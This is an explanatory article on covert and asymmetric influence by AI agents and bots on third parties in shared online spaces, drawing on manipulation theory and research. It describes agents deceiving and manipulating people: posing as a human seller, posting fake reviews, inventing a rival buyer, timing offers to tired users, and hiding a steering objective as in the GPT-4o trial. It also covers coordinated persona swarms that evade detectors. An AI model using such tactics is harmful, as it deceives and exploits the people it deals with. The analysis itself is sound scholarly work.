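# Undisclosed and asymmetric influence by automated systems on other users of shared online spaces

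## Automated systems and the other people who share a space with them

Software now does much of the posting, ranking, pricing and editing that people encounter online. An automated system is software that acts, writes, ranks or prices without a person deciding each step. The term covers simple bots that repost messages, recommender systems that pick the next item in a feed, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as negotiating a sale or repairing code.

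These systems often work in shared environments, which are online spaces, such as social media feeds and code repositories, where several parties act and see the results of one another's actions. What a system does there for one person also affects other people. This influence is covert when the people affected don't know a fact about it that would matter to their response. It is asymmetric when one side has much more information, capability, scale or control over the setting than the other can match. The two often occur together, but not always. A shopper may know that software sets a shop's prices and still have no way to match what the shop has learned from a million other customers.

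### The parties

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the automated system, and the principal is the one the system acts for. A shop that runs its own pricing software is both. When a private seller uses an assistant hosted by a large company, the company is the operator and the seller is the principal. The platform is the company or community that owns the shared environment and sets its rules. It is often an operator too, since it usually runs the ranking software itself. The affected user is a person in the shared environment who did not deploy the system but whose beliefs or choices it influences.

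Other writers use different terms for the affected user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services. This definition excludes the affected user, who uses the space while someone else uses the agent. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) review 58 studies and call a person a "non-user" if they do not operate an assistant but its outputs, actions or stored information involve them anyway. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use "bystander" in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

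*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "non-principal humans" for people such as the other party when Claude negotiates for somebody. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward that party without representing their interests, so they should not expect Claude to advocate for them. People expect roughly the same of a decent human agent on the other side of a deal.

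### How the affected user's position differs

Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen it, knows that software is answering, and can reword the request, change the settings or cancel the subscription. The affected user didn't choose the system. They came to buy a lamp or read the news where it was already operating, and often nobody tells them about it. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, describes a Facebook Marketplace buyer who agreed a price with Meta's agent Muse and thought throughout that he was writing to the human seller. Even if the affected user finds out, someone else still controls the agent's instructions, spending limits and off switch. The affected user can block the agent, or leave the marketplace and lose access to everyone else on it.

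Chatbots can also mislead their own users, but the company then risks losing a customer. Other people affected in a shared space pay the operator nothing and have no subscription to cancel. The usual design of these systems also leaves them out. As Chen and colleagues note, standard chat formats put human input under a single "user" role, and training then optimises the reply for that user.

The same review counted 118 distinct risks that arise when an assistant built for one person comes to involve others. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of them and had only proposed one for another 70. The review found no response to the remaining 16. These counts reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often anything goes wrong. Most of the people in the reviewed studies are not strangers to the assistant. The largest group is co-users and collaborators who address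 it directly. The second largest is people who receive messages or actions from somebody else's assistant, whose position is closest to that of the bargain hunter on a marketplace.

Remedies are even rarer in what developers and researchers publish about agents. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review, and it was a general work on contestable design, not an account of a particular agent. One researcher did the main coding, and the two had chosen the sample for its technical detail. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they do not publish, though these would do little for a stranger who does not know that an agent acted.

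### Three settings

In feeds and forums, people post, reply and vote, and ranking software determines which posts each visitor sees first. An automated system can do the ranking, or it can run accounts that post and vote like anyone else's. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which reports an experiment with AI agents on the social network Moltbook, warns that other participants may be unable to tell the agents' behaviour from human behaviour.

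An automated system in a marketplace can write listings, answer questions, haggle, reserve goods, set prices and rank search results. Meta (2026) reports more than 3.5 million new listings a day on Facebook Marketplace in the United States and Canada, and it now offers sellers there an AI tool that drafts the listing, suggests a price and replies to buyers who ask whether the item is available.

In collaborative spaces such as code repositories, shared documents, project boards and office calendars, an automated system can edit, comment, suggest wording or make changes that everyone else then builds on. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a coding agent that alters a colleague's work. A workplace agent may also send a message in an employee's name. The affected colleague or customer may see that a record has changed but have no sign that an agent changed it.

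### Taking part in a space and shaping it

In all of these settings, a system can take part in the space or shape it. A system that takes part does things other members could also do, such as posting, bidding, sending messages or editing a file. A system that shapes the space uses rankings, page layouts and defaults to determine what other people see, in what order they see it, and what happens if they do nothing. Affected users can answer a post or outbid a bidder, but they have no comparable way to respond to a ranking, and they rarely see how the same items might otherwise have been ordered.

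Platforms do most of the shaping of shared online spaces, but they sometimes give participants control over part of it. A marketplace may let sellers choose which delivery option is preselected, which gives the seller's software control of a small part of the page. Participants can also shape a space through numbers or persistence. If several hundred accounts upvote a comment, it moves up for everyone. A shopping agent can keep goods from other people without communicating with them. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* describes a test in which Meta's agent held ten one-of-a-kind luxury items in reserve for hours.

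An automated assistant can harm bystanders even if nobody intends it to. Yang and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, until the rest of the team struggles to coordinate its own work. They measure this kind of loss using empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions determine the state of the world some steps later (formally, the mutual information between the actions and the later state). They add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander.

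They then ran simulations on a grid, in which an assistant moved boxes to help one figure while a second figure pursued its own goals. The second figure lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. These percentages do not carry over to real workplaces, because the simulated figures follow fixed policies and never adapt to the assistant as office workers would. The comparison between assistants is more informative. With the layouts held fixed, the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. An operator who chooses the objective therefore has some control over what happens to bystanders. The harm in the meeting-room case also does not require secrecy, since the manager's colleagues could know all about the assistant and still have nowhere to meet.

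### A used bicycle

In an invented example for comparing cases, a woman wants to sell a used bicycle on an online marketplace. She asks $300 but would accept $250, and she hands the sale to an automated agent that can write messages, post reviews, time its offers and preselect options on the order form. She is the principal, the company that hosts the agent is the operator, the marketplace is the platform, and the affected user is a man who needs a bicycle to get to work.

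The seller has ordinary reasons to delegate. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, writes that he has sold everything from cars to Pokémon cards online. He finds listing an item easier than dealing with buyers who ask whether it is still available, how low the seller will go and whether she can hold it for them.

In the innocent version, each conversation opens with a notice that an automated assistant is answering for the owner. The agent gives the frame size and mentions a scratch on the fork. After four days without a sale, it lowers the price to $270 for everyone. It preselects free in-person collection on the order form. After the sale, it posts a review of the buyer that the owner has read and approved. All of this influences the man, if only because a prompt answer makes a sale more likely than a slow one. But he knows he is dealing with an automated assistant, and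 it is hard to think of anything he wasn't told that would have changed his mind.

In the troubling version, the agent uses the same abilities. It writes as if it were the owner and reminisces about weekend rides that never took place. It posts six glowing reviews of her from accounts that look like those of past customers. It has a record of the man's visits to the listing and waits until his fourth, late in the evening, to offer the bicycle for $290. The offer expires in ten minutes, and the agent falsely tells him that another buyer is already on the way. Delivery for $35 and a tune-up for $20 are already ticked on the order form, so he pays $345.

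The owner may have asked for none of this and typed only that she wanted the best price. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never intended, for example from training that rewards clicks or watch time.

The rides, the reviews and the rival buyer are plain lies, and would be if a human seller told them by telephone. The timing of the offer is harder to judge, because a well-timed offer need not contain a false statement. The ticked boxes were clearly visible on a form he could have read. Any account of what went wrong has to deal with these parts separately. It has to establish which facts the man lacked, whether they would have changed his response, and how far he could have matched the agent's record of his behaviour, its ability to wait or its supply of accounts. It also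 has to settle what the operator or the platform should have told him, and which of the practices the rules should forbid even when they are disclosed.

Requiring disclosure sometimes has nearly the same effect as a ban. A review labeled "written by the seller's software" is useless to the seller, so an honest label would end the practice about as well as prohibiting it. Disclosure would work less well against the timed offer, because the man could read that the agent had timed it to his habits and still feel pressured by the ten-minute limit.

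The inequality need not be permanent either, since the buyer could use an agent of his own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents acting for ordinary users could compare the standard terms that people lack the time to read, find others with the same grievance and coordinate complaints, though it concedes that these benefits will probably come with drawbacks. A buyer's agent that had compared the prices of similar bicycles would have been able to negotiate the price on equal terms with the seller's agent, but it would not have known that the rival buyer was invented.

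### Four kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean telling the affected user any of several things, and a rule that requires one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Kind | What it tells people | In the bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | That they are dealing with an automated system | Software writes the messages |
| Principal disclosure | On whose behalf the system acts | It acts for the bicycle's owner |
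| Purpose disclosure | What outcome the system pursues | A sale at the highest price the buyer will accept |
| Method disclosure | How the system influences them, for example by ranking, by a default or by use of their personal data | It timed the offer by his visits and ticked the delivery box in advance |

Suppose a seller runs an account tagged "automated" that recommends its bicycle in a cycling forum. Readers learn from the tag that software wrote the post, but not that it works for the seller, which most would care about more. If an agent instead signs a message with its owner's name, readers learn whom it represents but not that software wrote the message.

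The parties also differ in what they can disclose. The operator can say whose instructions the agent follows, but only the platform can explain why the listing came first in the search results. The platform's explanation may be rough because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, even designers do not fully understand how some of their models behave. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, most of the measures that researchers had tested for affected people limit what cameras and microphones pick up, while clearer notice that an AI system is involved in a group's decision had only been proposed.

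Shi and DiFranzo suggest that it may be enough for an affected person to know which action involved them, what authority the system claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected, without a full technical record. Principal disclosure covers the authority and the organisation. None of the four kinds of disclosure covers how to get a mistake corrected, so the man with the bicycle could learn everything in the table and still have nowhere to send a complaint.

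## What makes influence covert

An operator can hide an automated system's identity, principal, purpose or method, which are the subjects of the four kinds of disclosure. The use of personal data is part of method but needs separate treatment, because a buyer can know how an agent times its offers without knowing what data it uses. The bicycle sale shows which gaps in disclosure matter.

### One missing fact at a time

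If the buyer in the innocent version of the sale did not know that he was writing to the owner's automated assistant, the assistant's influence on him would be covert.

Suppose the agent drops its opening notice and writes as if it were the owner, though everything it writes about the bicycle is true. The buyer has no reason to care who typed the frame size. But when the agent writes that the bicycle rides smoothly, he assumes the writer has ridden it. Because he thinks he is dealing with a person, he may also bargain more gently, or mention that he needs the bicycle by Monday in the hope of some sympathy.

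Suppose the notice is restored, but the agent calls itself a "bicycle assistant" without saying that it works for the seller. The man asks whether $300 is fair and mentions that he could stretch to $290, which he would never have told someone he knew represented the seller. People decide what to confide and how far to trust advice by working out whose side the adviser is on, so hiding whom the agent works for is likely to matter in almost any conversation.

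Some aims don't need to be disclosed. A man buying a bicycle assumes that the seller's agent wants a high price. He doesn't know that the owner would accept $250, which would change his offer, but he knows that sellers keep their lowest price to themselves, and he can bargain with that in mind. It would be different if the owner had already promised the bicycle to a friend and the agent were collecting offers only to learn what to charge for the next one. The man would then spend his evening on a negotiation that could not end in a sale, with no reason to suspect it.

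Much concealment of method is trivial. Few buyers would mind if the agent tried five wordings of the listing and kept the one that drew the most replies. But if it holds back a genuine offer until late evening because tired people accept more readily, a buyer who knew this might wait until morning to decide. The same is true of how the agent uses data. A buyer would expect it to use his postcode to calculate a delivery charge. But if it infers from his four visits that he is keen, and quotes him $290 while everyone else sees $270, he would want to know, because he could ask for the lower price.

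### Manipulation as hidden influence

Most philosophical work on covert influence comes from the debate about manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, put hiddenness at the centre of it. Their definition has four parts:

1. The influence acts on somebody's decision-making.
2. The manipulator intends it.
3. It is covert. The target is not consciously aware of it, and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.
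4. It targets and exploits weaknesses in decision-making. Nearly everyone shares some of these, such as the habit of judging a price against the first figure mentioned. Others are personal, such as debt or a particular fear.

The third part separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. People usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them. Lying is a kind of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone without their noticing.

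The moral argument starts from autonomy, which the three understand as deciding for reasons one recognises and endorses as one's own. People are constantly influenced, but they can usually notice an influence, allow for it, and include it when they explain their own choices. They cannot do this with an influence they don't see, which may lead them toward ends they never chose or get them to act for reasons they would not endorse. Manipulation therefore does some harm even to a person it leaves healthier or richer, though the three accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm.

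They contrast two advertisements. A doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to influence anyone covertly. A psychiatrist's advertisement that appears only to people suspected of depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst, is manipulative. The evening offer for the bicycle resembles the second advertisement if somebody intended it. The ticked boxes for delivery and a tune-up resemble it less, because the man could have seen them by reading the form, though researchers use transparency tests for nudges to assess how easily people notice such things.

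Influence of this kind would still be covert if the system carried a label saying "automated". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that people can neutralise manipulation only if they understand who is behind it, what strategies are being used, and why. They doubt that ordinary notices can convey all of this, because a short notice leaves things out and a full one overwhelms the reader.

### Open manipulation and harmless secrets

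Some manipulation is overt. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) uses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who tells his daughter Janice all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. Janice feels guilty and cancels, although the tactic may be quite obvious to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) adds nagging and peer pressure, both hard to miss.

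Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum anticipated the objection. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed, and they hold that manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it. Klenk answers that whether manipulation occurred would then depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman has still done exactly what he would have done to a more trusting customer. The view also encourages governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would no longer make it depend on the victim's alertness, but the definition would still not cover a father who hides nothing.

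In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an online marketing expert, is approaching thirty and has no plans for children. She starts to see advertisements for baby products, recognises them as targeted and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision. A defender of the hidden-influence view could refuse to call this manipulation, and the disagreement would then be partly about what the word means. But people can see an influence and still give way to it, as with the ten-minute limit on the bicycle offer. Experiments on labels therefore need to record what people do as well as what they notice.

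Hidden influence can also be harmless. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation and affects a patient who notices nothing, which nobody would call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching software that chooses the order of maths exercises and whose purpose is to change what pupils believe. These cases do not refute the hidden-influence account, which requires more than secrecy, but they count against any rule that treats all undisclosed influence as wrong. Susser and Grimaldi (2021) make a similar point in *Measuring Automated Influence*: influence is neither good nor bad in itself, and the worry is about how a technology influences people and whose interests that serves.

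### Mistakes and carelessness

Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the mental state that the manipulator tries to produce, rather than by secrecy. *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with its own ideals, and defines manipulative action as an attempt to make one of them fall short of its ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it does not suit the situation. The invented rival buyer gives the man a false belief, and with it an urgency that the facts do not justify. On this view, Janice's father manipulates her by making her feel more guilt than a trip to New York deserves, whether or not she notices what he is doing.

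Nagging is a problem for this account, because a parent who is nagged into buying a phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle now defends a broader version, most recently in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). It defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way.

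Barnhill's 2014 definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, also requires falling short, but in a way that is typically or probably against the person's own interest. Under this definition, a friend who talks a nervous speaker into slightly too much confidence is probably not manipulating them. Barnhill has since questioned how much definitions help. In a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), she suggests asking what concerns people when they call an online influence manipulative, and then whether that form of influence is a problem. For the bicycle sale, that would mean judging the false rival, the record of visits and the ten-minute limit separately.

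Klenk looks at how the manipulator chose the method. On his definition, M manipulates S if two things are true:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by using a certain method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A seller who tells a tall buyer that the frame is large because its size is a reason to buy it meets only the first condition. The seller meets both if any remark that closed the sale would have done just as well. Klenk first called this second seller's attitude carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan with great care.

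The definition is very broad. Klenk is inclined to call a politician manipulative if she uses rational arguments only because she expects them to win votes. By the same reasoning, the bicycle agent manipulates the buyer if it mentions the scratch on the fork only because honest listings sell faster. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling will count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This reply is consistent, but it gives little help to anyone drafting a prohibition. A ban on manipulative techniques, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, needs a narrower definition.

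### Systems without human intentions

The bicycle's owner typed only that she wanted the best price. Suppose the agent arrived at late-evening offers by trial and error, and nobody at the company planned or noticed it. Whether the agent has manipulated the buyer depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the *use* of information technology to influence others covertly, so the intention belongs to the people using the technology. The definition does not clearly apply if neither the owner nor the operator meant to exploit tired buyers, no matter how well hidden the influence was.

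Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* holds that the relevant norms are the ones the manipulator believes in. Software that believes in no norms cannot try to make anyone violate them. The newer mistake account may cover such software, because it concerns how an influence operates, and software could benefit from people's errors without meaning to. Software could also meet Barnhill's 2014 definition, which describes what happens to the target and doesn't mention intention.

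Klenk has adapted his view to such cases by replacing intention with function. A recommender system may have the function of keeping people watching, and it selects the next video regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch it. On his account, that is enough to make the system manipulative, and the bicycle agent is manipulative on the same grounds. Klenk concedes that the criterion could classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

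According to Jongepier and Klenk, the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest a compromise in which people speak *as if* machines could manipulate them, even if machines do not literally do so. Another option, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to trace the manipulation back to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The encyclopedia also reports Marcia Baron's argument that a person can manipulate by wanting a certain result and being reckless about how to get it. Recklessness describes the bicycle case fairly well, at least if the operator rewards its agent for high prices and never checks how the agent gets them. This view also places responsibility on someone who can change the agent's instructions.

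### Measuring incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition themselves. They ask how researchers could measure each dimension in a real system.

The first is incentives. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, for relevant facts about the world and for the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control some fact X if the diagram contains a path

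decision → X → reward.

For the bicycle agent, one such path runs from the timing of an offer, through the buyer's tiredness, to the sale price. The right diagram is hard to draw because it is often unclear which nodes and arrows describe a real training process. A system may also never learn to act on an incentive, or it may manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

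Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition implies nothing about a machine's inner life. One proposed test checks whether the system had alternatives and expected none of them to do better, but a language model's expectations are hard to determine. In another, researchers change the effects of the system's actions and observe how it adapts. For example, they might give the bicycle agent simulated buyers who ignore deadlines. If it dropped the ten-minute limit and found some other way to hurry them, it had probably been using the limit to hurry buyers.

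Researchers could measure covertness by asking people what they noticed, but people are often wrong about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to report noticing something. An indirect measure is how well people understand the system, for example whether they can predict its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether influence should count as covert when people don't know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is present.

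They think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while one who knows about it and does not accept it is being coerced. Janice fits neither description well. It is odd to say that her father persuaded her when she may resent the guilt, and coercion is a poor fit because she could still have boarded the plane.

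Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. The bicycle buyer paid $345 in the troubling version of the sale and could have paid $270 in the innocent one. A news feed has no such obvious baseline. Researchers could compare it with a random order, newest posts first, a competitor's ranking or no platform at all, and they could reach different conclusions about whether the feed had changed someone's politics. Whether such a change was harmful is itself a political question.

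### A trial with hidden aims

Experiments can show how people respond to an agent with an undisclosed aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents based on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

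The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. The second agent had a hidden objective. It earned 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, including guilt trips and false urgency.

| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
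|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

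The financial figures for harmful switches come from the paper's results section. The abstract instead gives 35.8 percent for the neutral agent and 62.3 percent for the agent with only a hidden objective. In both sets, the gap between the neutral agent and each of the other two is more than 20 percentage points.

Between 76 and 87 percent of participants found the manipulative agents helpful, depending on the agent and the type of decision, compared with 87 to 98 percent for the neutral agent. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so more participants may have been suspicious than said so.

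The strategy list made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. But even the agent without the list had instructions to reason about each user's beliefs, emotions, and vulnerabilities linked to their personality before it replied, so it was doing more than hiding its objective. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to influence decisions is therefore a little too strong.

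The trial also cannot isolate the effect of concealment, because the agents behaved differently. The neutral one tried to help, and the others pushed people toward bad choices. To isolate concealment, the trial would have needed another group that knew what the same manipulative agent was trying to do before talking to it. People might have resisted once they knew, or they might have given way as Zaire did. The trial does show that people often follow an adviser that is secretly working against them, at least when the choices are hypothetical.

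The participants were using the assistant themselves, so they were not affected users. The closest marketplace equivalent is the "bicycle assistant" that does not say it works for the seller.

### A working definition

For shared online spaces, a definition of covert influence can be simpler than a theory of manipulation. The rough definition given at the start only needs to be more precise: an automated system's influence is covert if the affected user does not know, and could not readily find out, something about it that they would have considered in responding. This may be that the system is artificial, who it acts for, its aim, its method or its use of personal data.

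The words "could not readily find out" follow Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Under this wording, a clearly visible ticked box is not covert just because the buyer was in a hurry. The definition leaves out their requirement that the influence be intentional, because the buyer is equally unaware whether someone planned the evening offers or the agent arrived at them by chance. It also does not require harm or the exploitation of weaknesses, so covert influence is not always wrong, and open pressure may still be wrong.

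The definition uses "taken into account" rather than the stronger "changed their mind" because a person who would have given in anyway may still have wanted to know. It does not cover the owner's lowest price, which is a fact about the deal and not about how the agent influences the buyer. The invented rival does count, because the buyer does not know that the agent is using a lie to influence them.

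It is unclear whether influence counts as covert when people suspect it only in general terms. Klenk describes a Twitter user, Marianne, who believes that the algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She may be right about the feed as a whole and still be unable to tell which posts it promoted for that reason. It is also unclear whether influence is covert when it is disclosed in a notice that hardly anyone opens. People also differ in which facts they would take into account. Only some buyers care whether software wrote the messages they receive, so a platform with millions of users has to decide how many must care before it treats the fact as important.

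The hardest case is when nobody knows what the system is responding to. A pricing system, for example, may respond to a pattern in a buyer's visits that its designers have never noticed. The buyer cannot find out about it, and the operator cannot disclose it until someone investigates.

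## What makes influence asymmetric

Influence can be asymmetric even when the person being influenced fully understands it. The man buying the bicycle could learn everything about how the seller's agent influences him and still be at a disadvantage. The agent would still have a record of his visits and could hold out longer than a man who needs to get to work, and the seller would still decide which boxes are ticked by default.

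### Where the advantage lies

The most familiar advantage is information about the other side. The agent knows that the man has looked at the listing four times, and he knows nothing comparable about the seller. Guarding his privacy may not help him much. Benn and Lazar (2021) point out in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that a company can train a predictive model on data from as little as a fifth of a population. It can then infer sensitive facts about everyone else from details they cannot avoid sending, such as which browser they use.

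An agent may also be more skilled than the other party. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's quality into general intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. An aggressive disposition, for example, can help in a negotiation but do damage in customer service. When both sides use agents, the side with the weaker one may get the worse deal.

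Scale is a separate advantage, because one operator can speak through many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) estimates that a single adversary could run thousands of artificial personas, varied enough to evade detectors that look for similar behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says there is no proof yet that fully autonomous networks of this kind are in wide use. Sharp and colleagues note that adding agents brings diminishing returns when the agents are much alike, since their output overlaps. That limit matters less for influence, because readers may count five accounts with the same opinion as five opinions, even though the repetition adds no ideas to the discussion.

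Automation also reduces the effort each attempt takes. A human seller needs an evening to write to a hundred people, while an agent can do it with very little human effort. If each message has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Automation can therefore make it worthwhile to use methods that succeed too rarely to justify a person's time.

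Whoever controls the setting can also decide what help the other side may use. The buyer might want an agent of his own, but platforms' terms of service often let them block users' agents, and they often do so in secret. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes this practice and interprets Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity as a sign of an emerging standard under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's.

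Finally, people differ in how easily they can answer back or leave, which affects how much the other advantages matter. An agent that knows a great deal about a buyer can do little with that knowledge if he can choose from three similar bicycles elsewhere, but much more if every seller in his town uses the same marketplace.

### Experts and advertisers

Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, and advertisers know more about selling than most people know about resisting it. Asymmetry is not wrong in itself, since most professional advice involves it.

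A layperson can reasonably trust an expert without being able to follow the expert's reasoning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists the evidence a layperson can use: how well rival experts answer each other, whether other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records. Interests are often the easiest to find out about. In a comparison Goldman cites of published studies on new cancer drugs, 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a study can take the sponsor's interests into account.

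In the troubling version of the bicycle sale, the agent interferes with several of these checks. It invents customers, which creates both false agreement and a false track record. If it also hid whom it worked for, the buyer could not allow for its interests.

People usually recognise a poster as an advertisement, and since everyone sees the same one, a competitor or a journalist can dispute it. But when software composes a message for a single reader, nobody else sees it. Benn and Lazar suggest that people might resist an advertisement if they knew the same product was being sold to somebody else with a conflicting message.

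Their definition of exploitation offers one test of when inequality becomes a wrong. One party exploits another by intentionally using a significant and relevant asymmetry of knowledge, power or resources to get terms the other accepts but would never have accepted on a more equal footing. The $345 sale fits this definition well. Taken literally, though, the test is too broad. A buyer would not pay $300 if he knew the owner would take $250, yet few people would say the owner exploits him by keeping quiet. The test therefore depends heavily on which asymmetries count as "relevant".

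On one view, it is wrong to use an advantage against people who have no reasonable way to check it, bargain around it or go elsewhere. Buyers who don't know a seller's lowest price can still bargain or look at other listings, but they have no such response to reviews that secretly come from one operator, or to the ranking on the only marketplace in town. By this standard, doctors do nothing wrong by knowing far more than their patients, but they do wrong if they earn a secret commission on what they prescribe.

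### Five reviews, one operator

The effect of hidden scale can be calculated. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, which is odds of 1:1. Bayes's rule then gives

new odds = old odds × P(review | honest) / P(review | dishonest).

If an honest seller gets a favourable review from 80 percent of customers and a dishonest one from 40 percent, the fraction is 2, and each independent review doubles the odds. The same five favourable reviews can justify very different conclusions:

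| Where the reviews came from | Calculation | Odds that the seller is honest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five customers who judged independently | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 32:1 | 97% |
| Five customers, four of them partly swayed by the first | 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | about 4:1 | 81% |
| One customer's honest report and four copies | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| An operator who would have posted them anyway | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1:1 | 50% |

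The copies add no evidence because they would appear whether or not the first report was right. Goldman proves that a second expert's opinion adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who repeats 80 percent of a guru's claims, regardless of whether they are true, adds no more evidence than a follower who repeats all of them.

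In the third row, every sentence in the reviews may be true. The customer did collect the bicycle, and it was as described. But the reviews mislead the buyer because they appear to come from five separate customers. Labelling each account "automated" would not tell him that one operator runs them all, which he needs to know to move from 32:1 to 2:1.

Coordination can also make readers believe the opposite of the truth. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, studies a reader who knows how accurate each source is but wrongly assumes that the sources are independent. In its example, applied here to bicycles, one operator secretly controls ten accounts. Each account gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and the bicycle is equally likely to be sound or faulty. When the bicycle is sound, all ten accounts say so a third of the time. The other two thirds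 of the time, only four say so and the other six call it faulty, and which four varies.

Each account is still right 60 percent of the time, since 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%. But a reader who sees four accounts call the bicycle sound and six call it faulty will put the chance that it is sound below one in three. The operator reverses the pattern for faulty bicycles, misleading the reader two thirds of the time. With a single account, it could mislead the reader at most one third of the time, and with enough accounts that share approaches 100 percent.

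A reader who knew the pattern could always work out the truth, because ten or four favourable accounts would mean the bicycle was sound, and six or none would mean it was faulty. An accurate reliability score beside each account would not help, since the deception lies entirely in how the accounts fit together. Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case, in which the reader suspects no coordination at all. Their related work on media power shows that the owner of several news outlets can exploit the same mistake.

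Many people treat connected sources as independent, even after researchers explain how they are connected. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from four messages. One group saw four independent signals, such as 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other group saw the first signal, followed by its average with each of the other three, giving 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants could work back to the original signals and reach 7.75. Averaging the messages themselves gives 9.88, because the first signal is counted in all four messages.

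The median participant in the second group scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction), according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. The error almost disappeared in a simpler version with two messages. Most participants also answered correctly after seeing both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the overlap. This suggests that labels pointing out a shared source could help. However, the participants had a diagram of the connections, which someone reading reviews has to guess.

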